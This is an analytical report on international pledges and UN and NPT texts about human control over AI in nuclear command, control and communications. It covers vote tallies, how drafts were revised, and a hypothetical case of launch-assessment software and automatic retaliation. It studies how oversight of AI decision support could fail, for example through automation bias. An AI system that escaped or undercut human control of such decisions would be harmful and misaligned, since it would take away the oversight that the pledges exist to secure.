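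On a strict reading, the case breaks the American pledge in the 2022 review, because nobody authorised the assessment before the president saw it. The 2026 American wording is easier to satisfy, since a duty officer who forwarded the assessment without examining it might count as the human in the loop for informing the president's decision. Pakistan's "meaningful" control would depend on whether the president had enough time and information to disagree. Automation bias makes that doubtful when the assessment combines a precise number with a ready-made ranking.

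The promise of "sufficient time" appears in the same working paper as the commitment to human control. If the software saved two minutes in preparing the briefing, it would help the United States keep the promise about time but make it harder to keep the one about human control. To honour both, a government would have to use some of the time saved to have officers check the result.

Two variations of the case show which words in the promises matter most. In the first, the commander of NORAD examines the infrared and radar data separately and gives a personal assessment before the president sees the software's estimate. Planners also review the ranking. In the second, the president has authorised retaliation in advance. If the software detects nuclear explosions and cannot reach the president, it sends the order and fires the missiles without any crew.

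| Pledge | Original case | Officers check first | Automatic launch under prior authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and United States 2024; India | Satisfied | Satisfied | Open to dispute |
| 2022 joint formula | Strained | Satisfied | Broken |
| United States, 2026 report | Strained, or satisfied on a loose reading | Satisfied | Broken |
| Section 1638 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Contrary to the stated policy |
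| Pakistan's "meaningful" control | Strained | Probably satisfied | Probably broken |
| Russia, 2026 report | Unclear | Satisfied | Probably broken |

The last column is the most troubling for the narrow pledges, because "the decision to use" does not specify when a person must decide. A government could claim that a human had already decided when the president approved the plan. Most people would reject that argument, since the president could not have known the circumstances in which the missiles would be launched. A promise of human control over executing the decision would rule out that claim.

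A pledge limited to the decision also fails to cover errors that keep leaders from having a decision to make. If a classifier discards the one radar report suggesting that an alarm is false, leaders can't decide whether to heed that report because they never hear of it.

### How much are the promises worth?

Critics' first complaint about the pledges is that the terms are undefined. According to the SIPRI study by Su and colleagues, states broadly agree on human control but have yet to define which specific actions must stay under human oversight. Governments already interpret the same vocabulary differently in talks on autonomous weapons. Russia's objection to undefined terms was correct, though it was also convenient for Russia, which was resisting new rules.

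The pledges are also difficult to verify. States can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images can't show whether officers question a program's output. An inspector in a command post might find a person at every console and still not know whether anyone had overruled the software in an exercise. A software update could also quickly change the role people play.

China and India have released little official information about their command systems, according to a survey by Lora Saalman of SIPRI, summarised in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026). Analysts can compare an American promise with published budgets and testimony, but for China and India they have little beyond the promise itself.

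The complaint that the pledges ignore decision support is fair for the Lima statement and India's, but not for the 2022 formula, in which "informing" can hardly mean anything else, or for the versions in American policy and the Seoul blueprint that derive from it. However, nobody has explained what "informing" requires in those texts. Guerra, writing before section 1638 became law, argued that a human-in-the-loop requirement in American law was essential but insufficient, because a person in the loop can still defer to a faulty system. She also wanted research on AI safety and confidence-building measures with China.

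Supporters reply that the pledges require almost no concessions and establish a norm. The three Western governments described theirs as consistent with long-standing policy, so they did not have to abandon any plans to make it. Officials who object to an automated launch system can cite a written promise within their government, and a state that later built such a system would have to explain why it had changed its policy. RSIS (2025) named human control over nuclear weapons as one of three points in the Seoul blueprint that could help develop norms for military AI.

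The spread of the pledges gives this argument some support. Five years after the American commission's recommendation, all five nuclear-weapon states had made a related commitment, including Russia, which had recently objected to much of the language. Yet Russia may only have been describing its existing practice, and in the same national report it said that risk-reduction measures among the five could not produce results in present conditions. Nobody has shown that a pledge led any government to change a command system.

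A promise never to automate the launch decision might still matter if a government that feared losing its leadership in a first strike considered automating retaliation, because the promise would make that choice more embarrassing. Such pledges do much less to restrain software that merges warnings and drafts options, which several militaries are more likely to want. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the principle of human control.

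## Who backed the 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear command, and who opposed it?

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, and six voted against it, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had made a very similar promise three years earlier. States without nuclear weapons could pass the resolution over these objections because the Assembly decides by majority. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations, so governments can ignore them.

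### How Mexico drafted the text

Mexico began work on the resolution in July 2025. Many governments had already raised the subject in disarmament meetings, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls the resolution the General Assembly's first attempt to address the dangers of AI in NC3. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta submitted the draft with Mexico, and it is known as L.56 and dated 16 October. Ten more states, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, added their names before the vote. All sixteen sponsors have signed the TPNW and most have ratified it, so the draft came from the disarmament-oriented side of the dispute.

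Mexico made concessions to win more support. It assured the First Committee that the resolution would cost nothing and would create no new mechanism or process. Egypt, which voted in favour, complained afterwards that the text had lost "a considerable portion" of its ambition on disarmament and that the nuclear-weapon states had refused to support it anyway. Egypt did not list the cuts, but some of the adopted wording looks like the product of bargaining. States would report on their safeguards "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security", and the preamble welcomes research on using AI to verify disarmament. The title mentions only "possible risks", and Egypt and Zimbabwe both objected that the risks are real.

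The sponsors put their view of disarmament in the preamble, which describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use and states that risk reduction measures "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament".

Campaigners supported the draft too. In Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, a disarmament group that follows the committee's work warned of "catastrophic" results if AI brought hallucinations, opaque reasoning and speed into NC3. The group praised the draft even though its warning supports keeping AI out altogether and the draft calls only for human control.

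### The four operative paragraphs

The Assembly states what it wants in the resolution's numbered, or operative, paragraphs. In paragraph 1 it demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means that AI may be part of NC3, provided humans control it. It also means that the demand applies to systems without AI, so it would cover one like Perimeter.

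Paragraph 1 of the resolution is broader than any pledge nuclear-armed states had made. The 2022 joint formula applies only to "critical" actions, a limit the resolution does not contain. The resolution also does not define "control" or "oversight", so a government that wanted to comply would have to decide for itself how closely officers must supervise each tool.

Paragraph 2 is a request for nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish policies, if they have not already done so, "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control over NC3 that uses AI and stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". "Operationalizing" is the most useful word in the resolution because several governments have affirmed human control in a sentence, but a policy that put it into operation would have to specify who checks what, and when. The weakness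 is that the resolution doesn't define "nuclear-weapon States". In the NPT's sense, the term covers only five countries and excludes North Korea, whose law provides for automatic retaliation.

In paragraph 3, the Assembly stresses an urgent need for "common understandings" and for confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information that make a state's intentions easier to judge. It wants governments to develop these in the existing disarmament bodies, in regional forums and at meetings of parties to relevant treaties. The NPT Review Conference, which was due the following spring, fits the last category. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

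In the test case from the section on promises, software estimates a 95% chance of attack and ranks a strike as the best option, and the president approves the strike after asking one question. Paragraph 1 would probably require an officer who could examine and correct the estimate before it reached the president, so the case does not meet it unless an officer did this. The president's approval arguably satisfies paragraph 2, since the software did not start the decision by itself, but an automatic launch under prior authority would violate both paragraphs.

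### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) places the vote at the committee's 22nd meeting, on that date, though some accounts give 6 November. The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs, which lets a government object to one passage without rejecting the rest. It kept the sixth paragraph of the preamble, on the technical flaws of AI, by 94 to 8 with 47 abstentions, and operative paragraph 4, on returning to the subject in 2026, by 101 to 7 with 43 abstentions.

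| State | Preamble, paragraph 6 (flaws of AI) | Paragraph 4 (return to the subject in 2026) | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| France | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
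| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against |
| United States | Against | Against | Against |

The same six states voted against the resolution in the full Assembly a month later. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the other three opponents as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, which had not taken part in the committee vote. China, India and Pakistan again did not vote against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) finds it unsurprising that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained.

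China's abstention is the hardest to interpret. The preamble quotes with approval the promise that China made with the United States in Lima, but China's statement to the committee on 30 October dealt only with Japan's disarmament resolution and did not explain the abstention. Paragraph 2 is a likely reason, because China opposes uniform transparency standards for states with different arsenals, and a request to publish how its command system works would come close to such a standard. A yes vote would also have committed China politically to much more than the Lima promise did.

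The paragraph on technical flaws understandably drew the least support. It lists malfunction, exploitation and intrusion among the "inherent technical limitations" of AI. Switzerland, which abstained on it, said this mixes general digital risks with those specific to AI. The 1980 false alarm supports the Swiss point, since it came from a faulty chip in a system with no AI. The paragraph also describes automation bias as affecting training data and algorithm design, rather than the people who use the algorithms. Switzerland further objected that the wording might exaggerate by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. That objection seems too strict, because the paragraph says only that AI errors "could" have such outcomes.

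Pakistan voted for this paragraph but abstained on the resolution, so it apparently agreed more with the description of the problem than with the proposed response. Despite hosting the 2024 summit on responsible military AI, South Korea voted against the paragraph and abstained on everything else, making it the only umbrella state to oppose any part of the text.

### Too early, or too one-sided?

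Russia gave the fullest argument against the resolution. According to the United Nations transcript of 30 October, it called the initiative "clearly premature" because governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so they could interpret any commitment differently. It also said that the nuclear uses of AI should not be separated from wider strategic stability, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion. It urged other delegations to vote no.

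The complaint about definitions is only partly right. Paragraph 1 applies to every nuclear command system, with or without AI, so a government could comply with it without first defining AI. "Human control" does need a definition, which the resolution lacks, but in paragraph 3 the Assembly asks states to develop the shared understandings that Russia said were missing. A government mainly worried about vague terms could have supported that paragraph or proposed a definition. Russia also used an undefined term itself a few months later, when it told the NPT conference that it ensured "decisive human involvement".

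France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on 31 October on behalf of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly concerns other resolutions but includes a short paragraph on L.56. The three governments said that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI and repeated their commitment to human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

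That second sentence matters for American policy because the resolution cites the United States only for the narrower Lima promise. By joining the French statement, the Trump administration endorsed the full 2022 wording, including the words "all actions critical to", which its report to the NPT conference later omitted. This makes it less likely that the omission was meant to change the policy.

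Their complaint about benefits is accurate. The preamble mentions opportunities for AI in verifying disarmament and making it more transparent and irreversible, but omits better missile warning and more resilient communications, the uses that matter most to a government modernising its command system. But the complaint doesn't explain why they also voted against paragraph 4, since discussing an unbalanced text again a year later is an opportunity to correct it. The United States had a procedural reason. It told the committee on 3 November that recurring nuclear resolutions should come up every two or three years instead of annually. Britain and France did not make that argument in the joint statement. They may not have wanted the Assembly, where they are heavily outnumbered, to become a regular forum for questions about their command systems.

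Several states that made the same complaint voted differently:

| State | Vote on the whole text | What it said about balance |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | In favour | AI is neither inherently good nor bad; the text needed more on opportunities |
| Switzerland | In favour | The text could have shown better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war |
| Japan | Abstained | Risks and opportunities need a balance |
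| India | Abstained | AI could improve NC3; nobody should stigmatise a whole technology |
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | Too little on potential benefits |

Some governments objected to the imbalance and voted yes, while others raised the same objection and voted no or abstained, so the objection cannot by itself explain any of these votes. Each government also had to weigh the imbalance against the demand for human control. Australia gave the demand more weight. It said that the resolution sends "an important demand signal" about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that other countries expect openness about nuclear doctrine. This description is narrower than the text, because paragraph 1 covers the whole command system and not only the decision. The narrower reading may have made it easier for Australia, an American ally, to vote yes.

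Japan gave the demand less weight, but it praised Mexico's revisions and said it wanted to continue the discussion. It also voted for paragraph 4, which would bring the subject back in 2026. Canada and Belgium, which like Japan are US allies, did the same, although the United States, the United Kingdom and France opposed the paragraph.

New Zealand simply welcomed the text, but some other supporters would have preferred a stronger one. Egypt wanted to address the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons, including their design and maintenance as well as NC3, and called for an urgent discussion based on scientific evidence. Iran spoke of "meaningful human control" and said that states must never delegate nuclear decisions to autonomous systems. It hoped that future versions would include its proposals.

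Switzerland made the most practical criticism. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 November, it said the resolution doesn't address what is particular about human control in the nuclear field or specify how the follow-up should work. Both points are fair. Most of the resolution's vocabulary comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and without a timetable or a responsible body, the proposed "common understandings" depend on governments choosing to discuss them.

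### Does the nuclear divide explain the votes?

The committee's 167 votes show a clear pattern when sorted by each state's relation to nuclear weapons. The umbrella states here are Australia, Japan, South Korea and the 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons.

| Group | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Umbrella states | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| All other states that voted | 114 | 2 | 10 |

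Only Australia voted in favour among the 41 states that own nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, compared with about 90% of other states. The umbrella states were hardly split, since 31 of the 32 cast the same vote. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which belong to a military alliance led by Russia, voted in favour. Counting them as umbrella states would weaken the pattern slightly but not eliminate it.

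European Union members cooperate closely on foreign policy and AI regulation, but their votes on the resolution divided by NATO membership. The four members outside NATO, Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, all voted for it. Of the 23 in NATO, France voted against and the other 22 abstained. A general difference in attitudes to AI would be unlikely to match membership of a nuclear alliance so exactly.

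The allies may have abstained because they believed the text could interfere with deterrence, or because they agreed with it but preferred not to embarrass Washington. The voting pattern is consistent with either motive. The votes of Japan, Canada and Belgium on paragraph 4 suggest that at least a few allies wanted the subject discussed more than the states that protect them did.

Votes on two other resolutions suggest what Mexico's concessions achieved. In the Assembly, the annual resolution supporting the TPNW passed by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. It won almost the same number of votes as the AI text, but five times as many states opposed it. On 31 October, all 29 non-nuclear NATO members voted in committee against the New Agenda Coalition's resolution on disarmament commitments, but abstained on the AI text at the same meeting.

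Mexico seems to have turned opponents into abstainers without gaining many more supporters. The comparison is imperfect because umbrella states particularly disliked a paragraph about them in the coalition's resolution, and the TPNW would ban the weapons that protect them. Still, these governments clearly find it easier to tolerate a request to control nuclear command than a request to give up nuclear protection.

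The ten other abstentions came from Belarus, Bhutan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Fiji, Georgia, the Marshall Islands, Monaco, Mongolia, Serbia and Ukraine. Some have obvious ties to a nuclear-armed state. Belarus says it hosts Russian nuclear weapons, the Marshall Islands depends on the United States for its defence, and Ukraine wants to join NATO. The abstentions of Mongolia and Fiji are harder to explain this way, since both are parties to the TPNW.

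### Argentina and Burundi

Neither Argentina nor Burundi has nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, and neither explained its vote in the committee's meetings of 30 October and 3 November. Argentina also joined Israel and the United States in opposing two resolutions on nuclear weapons in the Middle East, and these three were the only opponents of the one calling for a zone free of the weapons. Argentina's vote on AI in NC3 therefore probably reflects its diplomatic alignment with the other two. However, it does not always vote with them. It abstained on the Assembly's resolution about military AI in general, which Israel and the United States opposed.

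Burundi supported both Middle East resolutions, so it does not reject all nuclear disarmament texts. In the Assembly it voted against the resolutions on AI in NC3, military AI in general and autonomous weapons, as did Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea. Burundi may have been following one of those states, or it may have its own objections to UN rules on military AI. Either way, its vote has little to do with the dispute between nuclear-armed and disarmament-oriented states.

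### The other resolution, on military AI in general

At the same meeting on 1 December, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which concerns all military AI and its effects on international peace and security. The Netherlands and South Korea first introduced a text on this subject in 2024. According to UN Transcripts, the Dutch delegate told the committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing their national approaches. The resolution accordingly asks for little beyond informal exchanges in Geneva, where governments could discuss a report by the Secretary-General, along with existing proposals for norms and possible next steps.

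This text passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan and the umbrella states neither opposed it nor abstained. The division over nuclear weapons almost disappeared in this vote. Iran moved the other way, voting for the text on NC3 but abstaining on this one.

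The vote totals don't show whether Mexico's resolution got about fifty fewer votes than the one on military AI because of its nuclear subject or its stronger wording. Mexico's resolution includes a demand and asks governments to publish their policies, while the other invites them to a meeting. Britain and France might well have opposed a resolution that demanded human control over all military AI, and might have accepted an invitation to discuss AI in NC3.

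The American position is clearer, because the United States objected to discussing the issue at the UN. In its *Explanation of vote*, it promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It said that resolution 80/58 risked starting a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces. It also said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It described itself as the "gold standard" for the military use of AI and offered to discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN.

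This is a strong reaction to a non-binding three-day exchange of views. The United States presumably fears what might come later, since arms treaties have often begun with informal talks. The Arms Control Association sees the American vote on NC3 as part of the same outlook and connects it with President Trump's call to win a "race" for global dominance in AI. That is plausible, though the joint statement with Britain and France did not mention UN control of AI. The United States thus had at least two possible reasons to oppose the nuclear text, and removing one might not have changed its vote.

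Britain and France did not oppose the broader resolution, so the objection to UN control of AI does not apply to them. They might therefore be more likely than the United States to accept a revised text on NC3 that said more about benefits and asked for less disclosure. Russia had argued that wider talks on military AI should come before any nuclear commitment, but it opposed both resolutions, including the one that organised such talks, which makes its argument less convincing.

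### What happened in 2026

Analysts disagreed somewhat about what the nuclear resolution had achieved. RSIS credited it with creating a key platform for continuing discussion of the human role in NC3. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, called it a cautious step towards risk reduction, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. "Platform" overstates the result, which was an agenda item. Mexico had deliberately avoided creating a body or a process, so nothing would happen between sessions unless governments raised the subject elsewhere. The agenda item does, however, give sponsors a regular occasion to introduce a new text and other states a chance to change their votes.

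The 2026 UN meeting on military AI came from the other resolution. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs organised the informal exchange, which brought governments and non-governmental organisations to Geneva from 15 to 17 June. It was the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Its mandate covered the risks and opportunities of military AI as a whole, so states could raise NC3 there, but they did not have to answer the specific requests in Mexico's resolution. Because the exchange was informal, it also could not settle the definitions that Russia wanted.

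Mexico continued to press the issue in the autumn. Its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said on 3 November that Mexico was promoting an international initiative to prevent AI from making decisions about the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). As he described it, the initiative covers more weapons than the 2025 resolution, because it includes chemical and biological ones, but it would constrain less of the command system, because it concerns only the decision to use them. This wording would be closer to the Lima promise, and nuclear-armed states might find it easier to accept. However, Velasco's short public description may leave out much of the proposal.

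The Assembly had placed AI in NC3 on the provisional agenda for that autumn's session. It is unconfirmed whether Velasco's initiative was a new draft resolution under that item, or whether the First Committee voted on one, so the nuclear-armed states' position on a second text is unknown.

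## What happened to the AI language at the 2026 NPT conference?

When the NPT parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, the first draft of their final document called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. By 21 May the conference president had removed that passage. Russia is the only state named in published accounts as objecting to the human-control language. The conference ended without an agreed document because of a dispute over Iran.

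### AI at earlier NPT meetings

The 2022 Review Conference had paid little attention to the subject. Its draft final document contained the word "technology" 27 times, but according to *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, published by King's College London, only one of those mentions concerned the effect of new technologies on nuclear risk or disarmament. In that sentence, the nuclear-weapon states would have promised to learn more about the weaknesses arising from "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities" and to reduce them as far as possible. They would also have promised to refrain from related actions "that could increase nuclear risks". The sentence did not name AI, and the draft did not explain what the five states would have to do.

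That document failed because of a dispute over Ukraine, not technology. In the final hours, Russia demanded changes to several paragraphs of the 35-page draft, including one on Ukrainian control of nuclear facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*. Russian troops were then occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made their promise of human control at the same conference, but in a working paper, which commits only the states that sign it.

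Outside government, Alice Saltini called for a moratorium on integrating AI into nuclear decision-making in the European Leadership Network's *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2023). She suggested the NPT's preparatory meetings as a place to start. A moratorium would have come close to the demand for no AI in NC3, at least for a time. By 2026, most of the governments that raised AI at the NPT were asking for human control instead.

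### What governments asked for in 2026

States submit working papers to suggest wording for the final document. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve non-nuclear-weapon states, seven of them umbrella states, submitted working paper 32, *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), dated 25 March. The 14-page paper never mentions AI. The closest it comes is one of its eleven risk-reduction measures, which repeats the 2022 phrase about "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities" almost exactly. The group took most of its recommendations from earlier papers, which probably explains the old wording. Mexico signed the paper, although it had led the UN resolution on AI in NC3 a few months earlier.

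Another working paper, from the Stockholm Initiative, was more direct. Sweden brought this group of non-nuclear-weapon states together in 2019 to look for disarmament steps that both sides might accept. South Korea described the proposal on 1 May in Main Committee I, which deals with disarmament. According to the automatic record by UN Transcripts, the proposal was for all nuclear-weapon states to commit, or reaffirm their commitment, to human control and involvement in decisions on nuclear use.

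Argentina, which had voted against the UN resolution six months earlier, told the same meeting that it takes part in the Stockholm Initiative and hoped the group's papers would contribute to the final document. This makes it more likely that its Assembly vote was about diplomatic alignment rather than an objection to human control as such.

Sethi and Samudra describe unusually broad support for some version of human control over NC3, though the versions differed. They list the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among the supporters. The table combines Sethi and Samudra's account with statements from the 1 May meeting.

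| Speaker | What it asked for or promised | Part of the system covered |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland | Some version of human control over NC3 | Potentially all of it |
| Costa Rica | Human control over decisions on nuclear use, and agreed measures on emerging technologies | The decision, with AI in NC3 named as the danger |
| Chile, El Salvador | Effective or meaningful human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems | The weapons |
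| South Korea | Human control and involvement in decisions on nuclear use | The decision |
| Belgium | "Meaningful human involvement" in nuclear decision-making | The decision, perhaps also the advice behind it |
| Cambodia | No delegation of the decision to an automated system | The decision |
| Italy | Study of AI's risks, and of its possible use in risk reduction and verification | No rule proposed |
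| Holy See | Efforts to "prohibit and regulate" such technologies in relation to nuclear weapons | Unclear, possibly all of it |
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing a decision; no delegation of the decision to AI | Informing, deciding and executing |

Several umbrella states went further at the NPT conference than they had in the General Assembly. South Korea and Belgium, which had both abstained on Mexico's resolution, now asked the nuclear-weapon states for human control themselves, but in narrower terms that covered decisions and not the publication of policies. Their allies had already promised this much, so the request was easy to make.

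Costa Rica based its request on international humanitarian law, which it argued requires human beings to make decisions that affect people's life and dignity. Human control of nuclear use would then be an existing obligation. No treaty on the laws of war expressly includes this requirement, and a government that rejected the argument could still accept human control as a policy. Palestine went further, listing the integration of AI among the kinds of modernisation that it considers a violation of NPT commitments.

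The Holy See came closest to asking that AI be kept out of nuclear weapons systems. But it spoke of both prohibiting and regulating, and the specific danger it named was delegating decisions to automated systems. It could have been asking for a ban on that delegation and rules for all other uses of AI.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the most detailed promise of the day in a joint statement that Britain read out. They repeated their 2022 wording and added that the ultimate decision to use nuclear weapons "should never be delegated to artificial intelligence". The 2022 wording had assumed that a human would decide but did not require it. Speaking for itself, Britain also repeated that it maintains human political control of its weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI.

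China's speech that afternoon covered no-first-use, missile defence, security assurances and transparency, but not AI.

### The passage on human control, draft by draft

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a 13-page "zero draft" on 6 May, ten days into the conference. Four revisions followed, making five texts, although some accounts count only four. The table shows the AI wording in each version for which it is public.

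| Draft | Human control and AI | Humanitarian harm | Risk reduction | Past undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times | Of "any use" of nuclear weapons | A step towards elimination | Validity of all existing commitments reaffirmed |
| Rev. 2, 17 May | "Full and effective maintenance at all times of human control"; reducing risks from AI | Of "any use" | Agreed measures, such as lower alert levels and data exchange | Validity reaffirmed, but the pledge to eliminate arsenals only recalled |
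| Rev. 3, 21 May | "Discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" | Of "the use" | Voluntary measures for the five to explore | Recalled |
| Rev. 4, 22 May | As in Rev. 3 | Of "nuclear war" | "Strategic risk reduction" | Recalled |

Many delegations welcomed the zero draft's sentence on human control, but Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that several found the draft too weak on AI in NC3. Some wanted it to require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure effective human control over decisions on nuclear use. This would have specified who had the duty, which the original sentence apparently did not, but it would also have limited the demand to decisions on use rather than the weapons themselves.

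According to the United Nations account of the closing meeting, a second passage on technology in the zero draft mentioned measures to reduce the risks from entanglement between conventional and nuclear forces and from interference with command systems and their communication links. Human control would not by itself address either risk.

Viet strengthened the main sentence slightly before he removed it. Hassan Elbahtimy, a scholar of nuclear policy at King's College London, quotes the Rev. 2 version and compares it with the next draft in *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy 2026). The Rev. 2 version adds "full" to "effective" and comes with a call to reduce the risks of AI. Even the fullest version demanded less than Mexico's resolution. It did not ask the five nuclear-weapon states to publish anything, and control over "nuclear weapon systems", as Elbahtimy paraphrases it, need not include the program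 that assesses a missile warning.

In Rev. 3, Viet replaced all of this with one phrase in a list of topics for risk reduction, "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". This removed any mention of AI or human control and introduced the word "benefits". France, the United Kingdom and the United States had complained in October that Mexico's resolution included too little about benefits.

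The 2026 text was in one respect weaker than the 2022 sentence, because it would only have had the nuclear-weapon states hold discussions. In 2022 they had been ready to promise to avoid technology-related actions that increased nuclear risk, but the document as a whole was not adopted.

Accounts differ on when the passage disappeared. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says it was dropped in the final draft of 22 May (Rauf 2026, *The Bomb Wins Again*). Elbahtimy, writing on 21 May and working from Rev. 3, quotes both the old wording and the new, so his earlier date is more reliable. The United Nations account compares only the first and last drafts, so it is consistent with either date.

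According to Sethi and Samudra, Russia had called the reference to human control unnecessary. This implies that human control is already assured, and Russia had promised "decisive human involvement" in its national report to the conference. But the previous October it had opposed Mexico's resolution as premature because nobody had agreed on what human control means. If the term is too vague to accept, Russia can hardly be certain that it already complies. Perhaps Russia is willing to describe its practice in its own words but does not want an agreed phrase that other governments could interpret and hold against it.

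The need to shorten the text may also have mattered. Viet cut it from 93 operative paragraphs in Rev. 2 to 45 in Rev. 3, and from 19 preambular paragraphs to seven. A passage that even one delegation disliked was an obvious candidate for removal. But he still included a phrase on emerging technologies, so he was not trying to save space by dropping the subject entirely.

### The other edits, and why they mattered

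In 2010 the parties expressed concern about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons. Under that wording, using a single small weapon is as unacceptable as a full exchange. "Nuclear war" suggests something larger, and Sethi and Samudra conclude that the change to that term made some lesser use implicitly acceptable. Mexico said in its closing statement that the change would "trivialise the use of nuclear weapons". It pointed out that the world's knowledge of the humanitarian consequences comes from two bombs and thousands of tests, none of which was a nuclear war.

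Nuclear-armed states have reasons to prefer the narrower phrase, "nuclear war." Some of them plan for limited strikes, so agreeing that any use would be a catastrophe would mean condemning part of their own doctrine. Rauf attributes the push for the narrower phrase to Russia. The United States was also uneasy with the original wording. Its delegation suggested, according to the Arms Control Association, that not every potential use would have catastrophic humanitarian consequences. The edit also matters for accidents, since one missile fired on a false alarm would be a use of nuclear weapons even if no war followed.

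Rev. 3 also made what looks like a smaller change, adding "strategic" to "risk reduction". The nuclear-weapon states use "strategic risks" to mean risks between major powers, to be reduced through dialogue among those powers about stability. The New Agenda Coalition suspected that disarmament would then have to wait for stability, and said the new wording "opened the door for more conditionalities". Other changes to the same paragraph of the draft gave it grounds for suspicion. In Rev. 2, Viet had urged the five nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures, including the "lowest feasible levels of alert". In Rev. 3, he called on them to "explore voluntary measures" and added that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures".

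The change to the language on alert levels may have been a greater loss for the safety of NC3 than the deletion of the language on human control. Lowering alert levels gives officers more time to check a warning, whatever software produced it, which a sentence on human control does not. But it would require the five nuclear-weapon states to change how they operate their forces, so the original wording was never likely to survive.

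The dispute was over whether to "recall" or "reaffirm" the nuclear-weapon states' "unequivocal undertaking" of 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. Reaffirming an undertaking means making it again, whereas recalling it only acknowledges that it was made. The five states had reaffirmed this one in 2010. On 18 May Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, asked Viet to restore "reaffirm" to avoid "any impression of a weaker commitment", according to UN Transcripts. But if a government that thinks security has deteriorated since 2000 reaffirmed the undertaking, it would invite questions about when it intends to fulfil it.

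The Arms Control Association attached less importance to the softer verb. Its press release from the last day, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), still described the final draft as reaffirming the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. The group's main complaint was that the five nuclear-weapon states would not agree to "negotiate" on disarmament with urgency, although Article VI already obliges them to negotiate.

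In return, Viet offered non-nuclear-weapon states a chance to question the five nuclear-weapon states about their national reports. Under Rev. 3, future Review Conferences would have discussed each state's report in a separate open plenary session, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected written questions in advance. Elbahtimy considered this the most concrete element of the draft. It would have mattered for AI because several national reports promise human control, and any party could have asked what those promises require of an officer on duty. According to Rauf, the last draft moved these discussions into private meetings.

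### Why the conference failed

The quarrel over Iran began on the first day, when the United States objected to Iran's election as one of some three dozen vice-presidents of the conference, a largely ceremonial post. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 2* (2026) reports that the American delegation had apparently considered forcing a vote, which could have stopped the conference before it started. Other states talked it out of this, and the United States and several others instead dissociated themselves from the election.

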